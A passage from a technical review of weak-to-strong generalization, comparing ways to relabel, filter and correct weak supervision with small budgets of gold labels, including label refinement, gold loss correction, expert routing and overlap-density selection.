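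An ablation, in which the researchers removed parts of the method one at a time, makes the case for relabelling look weaker. These are accuracies with the Qwen-1.8B supervisor:

| Version | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 88.1 | 80.9 | 81.4 |
| Smoothing, no P(IK) classifier | 89.9 | 82.3 | 81.4 |
| P(IK) classifier trained, weak labels unchanged | 90.0 | 82.6 | 82.3 |
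| Student's own labels where P(IK) is high, no smoothing | 90.2 | 83.1 | 83.1 |
| Full method | 90.6 | 83.4 | 83.9 |

Training the classifier alongside the main task, without changing any weak labels, produced about 60% of the full method's average gain over plain training. This part of the gain must come from the extra training on ARC, which used gold labels that the alternative objectives didn't have. Using the student's own labels added about half a point of accuracy on average, and smoothing added slightly less.

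The classifier also has to work on datasets for which it has no gold labels. When trained only on ARC, it ranked the questions the student could answer above the others with an AUC of 0.89 on SciQ and about 0.80 on BoolQ and CosmosQA. The AUC fell to 0.64 on Winogrande, a harder set of commonsense questions, and to 0.48 on GSM8K, slightly worse than guessing. A classifier trained on GSM8K itself reached 0.69. Using the ARC classifier on mathematics problems would therefore mean choosing which labels to replace more or less at random.

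### Letting the weak supervisor choose between answers

Judging an answer is often easier than writing one. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) rely on this to decide which labels to replace. The labels are demonstrations, which are complete written answers for the student to imitate. The weak supervisor that wrote them later compares each one with an alternative from the student.

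One round of the method, published in January 2025, works like this:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train one copy of the strong model on each.
2. Have each copy answer the questions in the half it did not train on.
3. Ask the weak supervisor to choose between the existing demonstration and the new answer.
4. Replace the demonstrations that lost, up to 15% of the dataset. If more than 15% lost, replace those for which the supervisor was most confident.
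5. Train the original pretrained model on the whole updated dataset.

Splitting the data prevents a model from relabelling questions whose wrong answers it has memorised. The supervisor's comparisons then provide a second check. If they are correct with probability $c$, whichever answer is the right one, the accuracy of the demonstrations changes by

$$c\,u-(1-c)\,v$$

before the 15% cap. With $u=15\%$ and $v=5\%$, as in the earlier example, a supervisor that chooses correctly 80% of the time adds 11 points, compared with 10 from accepting every new answer. At 70% it adds only 9, because it rejects too many good corrections. Comparisons matter more when the student is no better than its data. If $u$ and $v$ are both 10%, accepting everything achieves nothing, but a supervisor that is right 70% of the time still adds 4 points.

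In the simulated experiments, small language models acted as the supervisor. One was trained on gold demonstrations to write answers, and another was trained to prefer the gold demonstrations to worse answers from partly trained models. Ye and colleagues compared their method with DPO, which uses the comparisons to adjust the student instead of correcting its training data. Both methods started from a student trained on the weak demonstrations.

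Label refinement beat DPO in all four combinations of task and models. The tasks were school mathematics, writing database queries, and following instructions while refusing unsafe ones. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, with Gemma 2B supervising Mistral 7B:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 34.1 |
| DPO, comparing new answers with the weak demonstrations | 36.3 | 36.2 | 35.4 | 34.8 |
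| DPO variant for noisy preferences (cDPO) | 35.9 | 35.4 | 35.6 | 35.3 |
| Label refinement | 36.5 | 37.4 | 38.5 | 37.9 |

The second row, DPO, is the most informative control. It uses the same kind of comparison as label refinement but updates the model instead of the data, and accuracy falls after the first round. Ye and colleagues attribute this to DPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model. The student learns the supervisor's mistaken preferences if the penalty is weak, but can't move far enough to unlearn the errors in the original demonstrations if it is strong. Label refinement avoids this trade-off by training a new model from scratch each round. DPO did improve the student with perfect comparisons, so its failure here depends on the comparisons being unreliable.

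In another control, the researchers replaced the same share of demonstrations with the student's answers in each round, but without the supervisor's comparisons. Performance fell on every task. This is surprising because the trained students were more accurate than the supervisor on new questions, so replacing the supervisor's answers should have improved the data. Ye and colleagues suggest the cause was model collapse, in which models deteriorate after training on uncurated model outputs. If they are right, label accuracy isn't enough to predict whether relabelling will help.

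The researchers then repeated the experiment with labels from people, using Llama 3 70B as the student. Online workers spent one to two minutes writing each of 1,000 demonstrations for everyday instructions, and 30 to 60 seconds on each comparison. When asked to explain a random forest, one worker described an unmapped natural forest. A worker later replaced this with the model's explanation of the machine-learning method. Over two rounds, label refinement steadily improved the student, while DPO improved it slowly with a strong penalty and levelled off with a weak one.

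This is good evidence that the method works with hurried people, but weaker evidence that it works with people who can't judge the answers at all. Ye and colleagues note that the results looked most like their simulations with unreliable demonstrations and *reliable* comparisons, probably because these answers are easy to compare even in a hurry. The workers also chose fewer of the model's answers in the second round. Either the answers had stopped improving, or they were becoming too complex for the workers to recognise as better.

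### Why refined labels can stay biased

A curator can also relabel without training a first student. In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) put several weakly labelled examples in the strong model's prompt, ask it a new question and use its answer as the new label. In one test, weak supervisors wrote answers in the style of a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon-7B used the pirate style but named John Wayne. GPT-3.5-Turbo, given other pirate-style answers in its prompt, kept the style and correctly named Paul Newman.

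The researchers then trained GPT-4o-mini on data prepared in three ways, with Llama 2 7B as the supervisor. GPT-4o scored the trained model's answers out of 10 on a short version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions:

| Training data | Content | Pirate style |
|---|---|---|
| Answers relabelled from weak examples in the prompt | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| Labels passed through GPT-3.5-Turbo as an intermediate student | 3.8 | 8.4 |
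| Each question twice, with the weak answer and the strong model's usual answer | 7.9 | 2.4 |

The last row shows measured drift. As a substitute for the auxiliary confidence loss, the researchers mixed in the strong model's usual answers. This protected the content but removed most of the style that the supervisor was meant to teach.

Their theory explains when relabelling from examples should work. It treats the strong model as a mixture of concepts, such as personas, one of which is the target. If the prompt contains $m$ weak examples and the student trains on $n$ relabelled questions, its excess error is at most proportional to

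$$\frac{d\,\sigma^2}{n}+\sum_{k\ne k^*}\frac{\pi_k}{\pi_{k^*}}\,e^{-m\rho}$$

The first term is ordinary estimation error. It depends on the number of input dimensions $d$ and the noise $\sigma^2$, and it shrinks as $n$ grows. The second term comes from the chance that the strong model infers the wrong concept from the prompt. It depends on how common each concept $k$ was originally ($\pi_k$) compared with the target $k^*$, and it shrinks only with more examples in the prompt. A worse supervisor has a smaller $\rho$, so the prompt needs more examples.

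In August 2025, largely the same group set out the limits of this approach. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, make four main assumptions:

- A model answers a question by settling on a hidden concept and then writing an answer that fits it.
- The strong model already has every concept in its correct form. Ideal training would change only how often it uses each one.
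- The weak supervisor uses the concepts in the right proportions, but its answers within each concept are distorted.
- The strong model doesn't know what the distortion is.

Let $q(k\mid x)$ be the right proportion of concept $k$ for question $x$, and $p(y\mid x,k)$ the strong model's answers under that concept. Refined labels then follow the distribution

$$\sum_k \hat q(k\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,k),\qquad \hat q(k\mid x)=\sum_{k'} q(k'\mid x)\,P(k\mid x,k')$$

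where $P(k\mid x,k')$ is the chance that the strong model infers concept $k$ from weak examples of concept $k'$. Suppose every answer should be in pirate style, but the strong model recognises this from the examples only 90% of the time. Then 10% of the refined labels are in the wrong style. Relabelling a million more questions in the same way gives the same 10%, and the student learns the mixture.

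The two papers are compatible. Under the earlier theorem, this error disappears only as the prompt grows, and only if the distorted examples still resemble the target concept and no other. The later argument shows what error remains when the prompt is short or the distortion makes one concept look like another. It also shows that ordinary training on weak labels has a lasting error, because such training mixes the supervisor's biases with those of the untrained strong model.

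The researchers prove that a better procedure exists under further conditions. It estimates the concepts separately in the strong model's answers and in the weak labels, matches each weak concept to the nearest strong one, and then combines the strong model's answers with the supervisor's proportions. The procedure requires clearly distinguishable concepts, and the researchers say it may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

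They tested an approximate version on personas by clustering the strong model's answers and training it only on the cluster closest to the weak labels. The model learned the persona and stayed accurate. Refinement also preserved accuracy but transferred the persona only partly. The test was favourable because the researchers had given the strong model a mixture of a desirable and an undesirable persona to separate. The argument also depends on the strong model already having the right answers under some concept, so it doesn't cover a model that lacks the knowledge.

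### What separates the successes from the failures

The methods differ most clearly in whether they use anything besides the student's own predictions to decide which labels to change. In EleutherAI's loop, the student replaced all the labels. The more successful methods used outside information, either from a classifier trained on ARC's gold labels or from comparisons by a supervisor that had learned from gold answers. The best evidence that outside information matters is that performance fell when Ye and colleagues removed the comparisons in a control experiment. The chess experiments by Uzunoğlu and colleagues also fit this explanation, since passing labels along a chain of students helped much more when a trust function filtered them at each step.

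Relabelling questions the student has not trained on probably helps too, but no one has tested that separately. Ye and colleagues used held-out questions and EleutherAI didn't, but their tasks also differed. EleutherAI's students only had to classify, and may have had little left to gain. Students that write whole solutions can copy many more of the supervisor's mistakes, which leaves more for refinement to correct. The choice of task can't be the whole explanation, however, because *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports gains on SciQ, BoolQ and CosmosQA, which were among the datasets that Burns and colleagues used and EleutherAI reused. The ablation suggests that much of the difference between its results and EleutherAI's may come from the extra gold labels.

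Before training a second student, a curator can check whether relabelling is likely to improve the labels. Since $u-v$ depends only on examples where the student and the weak label disagree, the curator needs gold labels only for a random sample of those. In the worked example, the student would be right in 75% of the disagreements. An estimate of that share from 200 gold labels would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a student that is usually right when it disagrees from one that is right only half the time.

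## Spending a small budget of trusted labels

Checking whether relabelling will help is only one way to spend a few hundred gold labels. A curator has at least six other uses for them, and each calls for a different sample:

| Use | Examples that need gold labels |
|---|---|
| Train the student on them directly | Varied examples, including some that the supervisor gets wrong |
| Estimate the supervisor's error pattern | A random sample from every class |
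| Fit a reliability predictor | Many right and wrong answers from the supervisor, possibly on a related task |
| Set a filtering threshold | A random sample of the pool, kept out of the predictor's training |
| Correct doubtful weak labels | The examples with the lowest reliability scores |
| Test the finished student | A random sample of the inputs it will face, kept out of everything else |

Some of these uses require trusted labels before filtering starts. For example, Uzunoğlu and colleagues needed a labelled set to train their neural trust functions, which then filtered the weak labels.

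The best labels to check for one purpose can be misleading for another. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) searched for wrong labels in a set of human preferences by estimating how much each label had contributed to a reward model's bias towards long answers. Annotators who couldn't see the original labels then judged 47 of the 100 most suspect ones to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random ones. Checking the suspect labels is clearly the better way to find mistakes to correct, but a curator who took 47% as the error rate of the whole dataset would overestimate it more than threefold.

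Using the same gold labels to train a reliability predictor and to choose its threshold causes a different problem. A flexible predictor can memorise 300 gold labels, so it will look almost perfect on them, and a threshold chosen on them will let through too many errors. Choosing the best of several finished students on a test set also tends to make the winner's score on that set too high. Suppose ten students are all 80% accurate, their mistakes are unrelated, and the curator tests them on the same 200 gold labels. The best of the ten will score about 84% on average, by luck.

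Once the curator has fixed a threshold, the gold labels used to set it can safely go into the training data. But the final test labels have to be kept out of every earlier decision.

### Training on the gold labels

Training the student directly on the gold labels is the simplest option, and more complex methods often fail to beat it. Zhu, Shen and colleagues tested this in *Weaker Than You Think* (2023), using eight language datasets whose weak labels came mostly from simple rules. They compared plain training on the weak labels with four methods designed for noisy labels. When evaluating such methods, researchers had usually used a gold-labelled validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop training.

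Without those gold labels, none of the methods clearly improved on the weak labels themselves. Choosing settings with a weakly labelled validation set worked no better than choosing them at random. The methods worked when gold labels were used for validation, but on most of the classification datasets the same labels were more useful as training data once there were 10 to 20 per class.

The best simple recipe was to train on all the weak labels and then on the gold ones. It matched or beat the more elaborate methods, even when those also ended with training on gold labels. But the weak labels helped little once there were 50 gold labels per class, adding less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

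Zhu and colleagues also varied how many of the gold labels agreed with the weak ones. Students did best when about half agreed, and much worse when more than 70% did. A gold label that matches the weak one adds little and may reinforce the supervisor's bias. If a supervisor is 90% accurate, it will agree with about 90% of a random gold sample. A curator buying labels for training should therefore favour examples where the supervisor is probably wrong.

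These students were small by current standards, and keyword rules produce cruder weak labels than a language model does, so the figure of 10 to 20 labels per class may not apply to current models.

### When to buy cheap labels and when to buy good ones

*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, October 2024) studied this choice by pricing a gold label at $1 and a weak label at $0.10. These prices are notional, because the labels they stand for would cost far more in practice. The paper used the same models as EleutherAI's relabelling experiments, with Qwen1.5-0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. The student trained first on weak labels and then on different examples with gold labels.

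The table gives the best result at each budget, averaged over three sets of yes-or-no questions. The label counts are calculated from the rounded shares that were published, assuming that the whole budget was spent.

| Budget | Best share of weak labels | Weak labels | Gold labels | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 170 | 0 | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 650 | 0 | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 1,220 | 135 | 77% |
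| $1,025 | 30% | 420 | 980 | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 0 | 4,097 | 87% |

With a budget of $257, nine in ten of the labels should be weak, which means spending about $122 on weak labels and $135 on gold ones. This mixture worked better than spending the whole budget on either 2,570 weak labels or 257 gold ones.

Mallen and Belrose describe three regimes. When money is very short, even imperfect labels move the student in the right direction, and the curator should buy as many as possible. At intermediate budgets, the student has learned most of what the weak labels can teach, so the next dollar is better spent on gold, but there isn't enough money to train on gold alone. With a large budget, weak labels are no longer worth buying. In a version with five datasets, the first regime ended somewhere above $64 and the last began by $1,024. (The table's mixture at $1,025 is nearly the same as buying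 only gold, since the weak labels cost about $42.)

The choice of gold examples made a small difference. When the researchers bought gold labels for the examples on which the half-trained student was least certain, accuracy at $257 rose from 77% to 79%. Choosing examples this way did not help at the other budgets in the table, and it makes annotators wait for the first stage of training to finish.

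The dollar ranges are specific to these models. With a better supervisor, Qwen1.5-4B, weak labels alone were more effective, so there was less reason to mix in gold labels. A better student needs fewer gold labels. On MMLU, 1,024 gold labels did not reliably bring out Llama 3 8B's knowledge, but 256 brought out most of the 70B version's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with about ten. Today's models are much stronger than any of these, so a few hundred gold labels may be enough to make weak ones redundant on tasks where the student already has most of the necessary knowledge. However, the study covers only yes-or-no classification, and it is unclear whether the same is true of long answers or of tasks that require more than 99% accuracy.

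The budgets also leave out the 8,000 gold labels used to train the supervisor. This is reasonable if the small model represents a cheap human labeller, but a curator who had to train a supervisor would do better to give those labels to the student.

Mallen and Belrose tried only one order of training, with the gold labels last. The earlier *Fidelity-Weighted Learning* (Dehghani, Mehrjou and colleagues, 2017) compared students trained on weak labels and then gold ones with students trained on an alternating mixture. Finishing on gold was better on three of four datasets, but the differences were small. On two sentence sentiment datasets, it scored 70.8 compared with 70.3 for the mixture, and 64.4 compared with 63.2.

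### Correcting a known pattern of errors

Gold labels can also show how the supervisor tends to be wrong, which lets the curator correct for errors in labels that nobody has checked. Suppose the task is to decide whether a piece of code has a security flaw. The curator has gold labels for 100 flawed pieces and 100 sound ones, and the supervisor labels the same 200:

| True class | Supervisor's label: flawed | Supervisor's label: sound |
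|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 40 | 60 |
| Sound | 5 | 95 |

Dividing each row by its total gives the confusion matrix $C$, where $C_{ij}$ is the chance that an example of class $i$ gets label $j$.

A student trained on the raw labels will learn that flawed code has a 40% chance of being labelled "flawed", and will therefore call it sound. The correction is to train the student to predict what the supervisor would say, while keeping its own opinion separate. If the student gives probability $p$ to a flaw, the supervisor's chance of answering "flawed" should be

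$$0.40\,p + 0.05\,(1-p) = 0.05 + 0.35\,p.$$

Training compares this number with the weak labels. Flawed code gets the label "flawed" 40% of the time, which fits $p=1$, and sound code gets it 5% of the time, which fits $p=0$. So the student can learn the right answer even though most of the labels on flawed code are wrong. After training, the curator drops the correction and uses $p$.

The matrix has to be accurate, and its accuracy depends on the number of gold labels in each class. With 100 flawed pieces, the standard error of the 40% figure is about 5 percentage points. If only one piece in 20 is flawed, a random sample of 200 will contain about ten of them, and the standard error rises to about 15 points.

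A bigger weakness is the assumption that errors depend only on the true class. The supervisor in the example may catch every simple flaw and miss every subtle one. If simple flaws make up 40% of the total, the matrix will be almost the same, but subtle flaws will get the label "flawed" no more often than sound code does. The correction removes a bias against a class, but the student will still classify code with subtle flaws as sound, because the supervisor's labels don't distinguish the two.

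*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) applied this kind of correction to deep networks and estimated the matrix without gold labels. *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, by Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), introduced gold loss correction, which estimates the matrix from a trusted subset. Their trusted images had no weak labels, so they first trained a classifier on the weakly labelled images and averaged its predicted probabilities over the trusted images in each class. They then trained the final model on both sets, applying the correction only to the weak labels.

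The method worked very well when the researchers introduced label errors that fit its assumption. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they flipped labels from each class to one other class at 11 rates. With 5% of the labels trusted, correction reduced the average error from 53.3% to 6.6%.

The gains were much smaller with labels from a real weak classifier, which was right only 40% of the time:

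| Trusted share of CIFAR-10 | Gold labels only | All labels, uncorrected | Gold loss correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 62.9% error | 28.3% error | 26.9% error |
| 5% | 39.6% error | 27.1% error | 21.9% error |
| 10% | 31.3% error | 25.9% error | 19.2% error |

With 500 trusted images (1%), correction helped by only 1.4 points. The researchers suggest that the weak classifier had little bias to correct. They had deliberately made its answers more random, so we probably can't learn much from this test about supervisors with strong systematic errors.

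A similar method can correct people's errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical and scientific data. The researchers asked for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers and used gold-labelled cases to recalibrate them, for each worker or for the whole crowd. Image classifiers trained on the recalibrated crowd labels were better calibrated and better at detecting rare events.

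Fidelity-weighted learning, the method that Dehghani and colleagues proposed in 2017, allows the correction to vary from one example to another:

1. Train the student on the weak labels.
2. Using the student's internal representation of the examples, fit a Gaussian process to the gold labels. This is a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the examples it was fitted to. It gives every example a new label and an uncertainty $\Sigma$.
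3. Train the student on the new labels, multiplying the size of each update by $e^{-\beta\Sigma}$. With $\beta=1$, an uncertainty of 2 reduces an update to 14% of its normal size.

On the two sentiment datasets, training on the new labels weighted by their uncertainties scored 74.7 and 68.3, about four points more than training on weak labels and then on gold labels. Using the new labels without the uncertainties scored 72.0 and 65.9, so the weighting accounted for more than half of the gain. Most of the confident labels were close to gold examples, and elsewhere the student largely kept what it had learned from the weak supervisor. The method therefore needs gold labels in every region where the supervisor makes mistakes.

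### What gold labels can certify

A curator may also want to know whether a student trained on a supervisor's labels will be more accurate than the supervisor. The supervisor's accuracy is not enough to determine this. Li and Cai give an example of two sets of supervisors, each with an average squared error of 5. The error has two parts, of size 4 and 1, and the student can represent only one of them. Even with perfect labels, the student would have an error of 2 because it cannot represent the target exactly.

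| | Error the student can represent | Error it cannot represent | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set of supervisors | 1 | 4 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Second set of supervisors | 4 | 1 | 2 + 4 = 6 |

Training reduces the error from 5 to 3 in the first case and raises it to 6 in the second.

A curator can use gold labels to tell the two cases apart. Let $f$ be the true answer, $g$ the supervisor's answer and $s$ the answer of a student trained on that supervisor. The reduction in average squared error is

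$$\mathbb E[(g-f)^2]-\mathbb E[(s-f)^2] = \mathbb E[g^2]-\mathbb E[s^2]-2\,\mathbb E[f\,(g-s)].$$

The curator can calculate the first two terms on the right from unlabelled examples. Only the last term depends on the true labels, and the curator can estimate it by multiplying each gold label by the difference between the two models' answers and averaging the results. If the estimated reduction is larger than its margin of error, the curator can conclude that the student is better than the supervisor.

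The number of gold labels needed depends mainly on the size of the reduction being certified, and halving that size quadruples the number. Checking several supervisors at once takes more labels only if the checks are really different. In simulations with a 90% chance of getting every answer right, 100 to 110 gold labels were enough for anywhere from 2 to 256 identical checks. For independent checks, the number needed rose from 175 to 749.

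Gold labels can also be used to choose how to blend several supervisors. The expected loss from imperfect weights is at most proportional to $(m-1)/n$, where $m$ is the number of supervisors and $n$ the number of gold labels. If the labels are $+1$ and $-1$, 400 gold labels are enough to blend five supervisors with an expected excess squared error of at most $4/400 = 0.01$. Learning the task itself from 400 gold labels could be far harder, because a large student has many more than four parameters to estimate.

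This is a theoretical counterpart to Mallen and Belrose's regimes. Weak supervision works better when gold labels are scarce relative to the complexity of the target. But even the best blend leaves some error, and a student trained on enough gold labels does better.

The certificates cover averages, and a random gold sample may miss rare inputs. If one input in 1,000 is of a certain kind, a random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of including none. Li and Cai show that the resulting loss can be large if the target takes extreme values on such inputs. Their results cover only linear students, and all their experiments use synthetic data, so their label counts are not a guide to how many labels fine-tuning a language model needs.

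### Sending only the doubtful labels to people

Targeted correction spends the gold labels where the weak ones are most likely to be wrong. *ACT as Human* (2025) writes the general operation as

$$\text{final label}_i = (1-\delta_i)\,\tilde y_i + \delta_i\, y_i^{\text{human}},$$

where $\delta_i$ is 1 for an example sent to a person and 0 for the rest. Methods differ in how they choose $\delta_i$. *Human-Corrected Labels Learning* (2025), for instance, asks a person to label an image only if several vision-language models disagree about it. That is cheap, but it accepts every mistake that the models share.

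Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, choose the examples so that the finished dataset meets a chosen error limit:

1. An AI model labels every example and gives each label an uncertainty score.
2. Experts label a small random sample.
3. For each possible cut-off, the curator uses the sample to calculate an upper bound on the share of the whole dataset that would be wrong if the AI labels below the cut-off stayed.
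4. Starting from the most certain labels, the curator raises the cut-off until the bound exceeds the limit. Experts label everything from that point up.

This procedure needs no correction for trying many cut-offs. Accepting another AI label can never reduce the number of errors in the whole dataset, so the true error first exceeds the limit at a single point, and the procedure can fail only if the bound fails there. The filtering thresholds discussed earlier do need a correction, because the error rate among retained labels can fall as well as rise.

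A single expert sample can favour doubtful labels and still give an unbiased estimate of the overall error rate, as long as the curator knows every example's chance of selection. If the curator checks some examples with probability 0.5 and others with probability 0.05, each error found in the first group counts as 2 errors and each one in the second counts as 20.

With a limit of 5% and a 95% chance of meeting it, experts still had to label most of the text:

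| Task | AI model | Error with AI labels only | Share labelled by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of news articles | GPT-4o | 37.7% | 86% |
| Headlines' stance on global warming | GPT-4o | 24.8% | 72% |
| Misinformation | GPT-4o | 18.6% | 82% |
| ImageNet photographs | ResNet-152 | 21.7% | 40% |

GPT-4o made fewer mistakes on misinformation than on global warming, yet experts had to label more of the misinformation examples, probably because its stated confidence was a worse guide to which labels were wrong. A fixed rule that sent every label with at least 10% uncertainty to experts saved more work on these two tasks, but it left error rates of 7.1% and 10.1%.

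Better uncertainty scores greatly reduced the share of news articles that experts labelled. Candès and colleagues used some gold labels to train a router, which chose between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each article and estimated the uncertainty of the resulting label. Experts labelled 58% of the articles, down from 86% with GPT-4o alone.

The guarantee covers the whole dataset, most of which may be expert labels with no errors. In the news test with GPT-4o alone, total error reached about 4% in the worse runs. All of those errors were among the roughly one in seven labels that came from GPT-4o, so at least a fifth of its retained labels were probably wrong. A student could still learn a systematic error from those labels.

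*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) needed far fewer human labels but offers no such guarantee. GPT-4o first chose the better of two chatbot replies or summaries in each pair, and the researchers trained a reward model on those labels. They then ranked the pairs by how strongly the reward model agreed with GPT-4o's label. They kept the labels with the strongest agreement, automatically reversed those with the strongest disagreement, and used human labels for the next most doubtful group. They trained a new reward model on the result and repeated the process.

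On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless replies, human labels for 6% of the data raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. On TL;DR, a set of summaries, 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The researchers concentrated these labels on a random quarter of each dataset, so people labelled about one in four of the examples there. The final reward model then labelled the full dataset, and a language model trained on the result. The table shows how often a judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, preferred that model's answers to those of its starting model:

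| Source of preference labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Humans only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The methods in the second and third rows used the same number of human labels, so the advantage comes from choosing and using them better. Targeting even beat using human labels for the whole dataset, which the researchers attribute to leaving out noisy examples.

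How the human labels were used in training mattered as much as the choice of examples to label. The full method counted each human label four times and left out many of the doubtful AI labels. In an ablation on HH-RLHF, it raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7% in five rounds. With the same rate of human labelling but neither of these steps, accuracy reached only 75.8%, about the same as with no human labels (75.7%). A few hundred corrections may have little effect if thousands of uncorrected errors outweigh them.

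Human corrections are also less reliable when reviewers can see the label they are checking. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people reviewing AI suggestions corrected fewer mistakes when they had to supply the right value themselves. Hiding the weak label, as in the search for biased preferences, prevents reviewers from simply accepting it, but they then have to label each example from scratch.

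## Choosing training examples by overlap density

Gold labels, filters and corrections all aim to make labels more accurate, but an accurate label helps little if the student has nothing left to learn from the example. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) therefore examines the examples themselves. It distinguishes easy patterns, which both the weak model and the strong student can use, from hard patterns, which only the strong student can use. An example may contain either kind, both or neither. Examples with both are overlap points, and their share of a dataset is its overlap density.

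The supervisor labels most overlap points correctly because it can rely on the easy pattern. These points also contain the hard pattern, so the student can learn from their labels what the hard pattern means. It can then apply the hard pattern to hard-only points, on which the supervisor does little better than chance. If this account is right, the student's progress on hard patterns depends on the number of overlap points, not on the size of the dataset.

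### A worked example

Suppose the task is to decide whether a film review is positive. The supervisor recognises only telling words such as "excellent" and "dreadful". The student can also recognise an implied opinion, as in "I checked my watch six times". In a pool of 1,000 reviews, 600 have only a telling word, 200 have only an implied opinion and 200 have both. The supervisor labels 95% of the reviews with a telling word correctly, and 50% of those without one. An implied opinion always matches the true label.

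| Reviews used for training | Purity | Reviews with an implied opinion | Weak labels that match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 86% | 400 | 72.5% |
| Whole pool plus 1,000 easy-only reviews | 90.5% | 400 | 72.5% |
| Whole pool plus 200 overlap reviews | 87.5% | 600 | 80% |
| 200 easy-only reviews | 95% | 0 | – |
| 200 random reviews with a telling word | 95% | 50 | 95% |
| 200 overlap reviews | 95% | 200 | 95% |

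Adding 1,000 easy-only reviews raises purity by 4.5 points, which is more than adding 200 overlap reviews does. But only the overlap reviews give the student new evidence about implied opinions, increasing the number of implied opinions in its training data by 50%.

Confidence filtering would remove the hard-only reviews and leave 800 with a purity of 95%. Only a quarter of those are overlap points, and purity doesn't distinguish them from the rest, because the supervisor is equally accurate on both. A curator who can train on all 800 will include every overlap point, so identifying them matters more when the curator can collect or train on only a limited number of examples.

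### Why the student would learn the hard pattern

This argument has a gap. Shin and colleagues assume that the weak label depends only on the easy pattern, so a student could fit every weak label while ignoring the hard pattern. With unlimited data and training, the best-fitting student would copy the supervisor.

Their main theorem excludes such a copy by assumption. It requires a property they call expansion: any large enough group of correctly labelled overlap points must have neighbours among a good share of the hard-only points that the supervisor gets wrong. A number $c$ measures the strength of expansion. The student must also agree with most weak labels on overlap points and usually give neighbouring examples the same answer. A copy of the supervisor would fail this last condition, because it would get an overlap point right and its hard-only neighbour wrong.

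Under these assumptions, the theorem limits the student's error on the hard-only examples of each class. The limit is the supervisor's error on them, plus the rate at which the student disagrees with the supervisor on them, minus a correction. The correction grows with $c$ and shrinks if the student rejects correct labels on overlap points or treats neighbours inconsistently. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 40% of hard-only examples, the student disagrees with it on 35%, $c$ is 0.8, and those two failings affect 10% of the correctly labelled overlap points. The student's error is then at most

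$$0.40 + 0.35 - 2\times0.8\times0.40\times(1-0.10) = 17.4\%.$$

The assumptions already imply much of the result, since a student that is right on overlap points and treats neighbours alike will also be right on the neighbours. Overlap density doesn't appear in the bound, so the theorem doesn't show how many overlap points a student needs.

Oh and colleagues found such a quantity in a simpler setting. They analysed gradient descent on synthetic images containing an easy signal, a hard signal or both. The supervisor can only guess on images that contain just the hard signal. When data are scarce, the student succeeds if $n\,p^2$ is above a threshold, where $n$ is the number of examples and $p$ is the overlap density. The threshold depends on the noise and the strength of the hard signal. Halving the overlap density therefore quadruples the number of examples the student needs.

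In the film example, $n\,p^2$ is $1{,}000\times0.2^2=40$. Adding 1,000 easy-only reviews doubles $n$ but halves $p$, so $n\,p^2$ falls to 20. By this formula, extra easy data can make the hard pattern harder to learn, presumably because the student memorises irrelevant details of each new example. The result also requires overlap points to outnumber hard-only points by a large enough factor.

The analysis also suggests why overtraining can undo a student's gains when data are plentiful. Once the student has learned both signals, the mislabelled hard-only examples have the largest remaining losses, and fitting them can make the student forget the hard signal and drift towards copying the supervisor.

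Oh and colleagues also tested pairs of handwritten digits, with the digits 4 to 9 dimmed to 2% of their brightness to make them hard. The student scored 1.4 points below its supervisor with 500 training examples, 2.4 points above with 1,000 and 0.7 points above with 2,500. These are averages of five runs, which varied by several points.

### Finding overlap points

Real examples don't come divided into easy and hard patterns. Shin and colleagues estimate which ones are overlap points from the supervisor's confidence and the similarity between examples:

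1. The supervisor labels the pool, and the curator records the probability it gives to each chosen answer.
2. The curator sorts these probabilities and finds the change point, where the average shifts most sharply. With confidences of 0.52, 0.55, 0.58, 0.90, 0.93 and 0.97, the cut falls between 0.58 and 0.90. Examples below the cut count as hard-only.
3. Each remaining example $i$ gets an overlap score, which is its similarity to the closest example in the hard-only group $H$:

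$$s_i = \max_{h\in H}\,\left|\cos(x_i, x_h)\right|$$

4. The curator sorts these scores and finds a second change point. Examples above it count as overlap points and those below it as easy-only.

The vectors $x$ are a network's last-layer activations. The formula uses the absolute value because, in the researchers' model, the hard pattern points in opposite directions for the two classes.

The detected shares varied a lot between datasets. These are calculated from the average counts over 20 runs:

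| Dataset | Easy-only | Hard-only | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Polarity (product reviews) | 15% | 8% | 77% |
| BoolQ | 19% | 30% | 50% |
| HH-RLHF | 6% | 55% | 40% |
| HellaSwag | 10% | 59% | 31% |
| PAWS (misleadingly similar sentences) | 36% | 51% | 13% |

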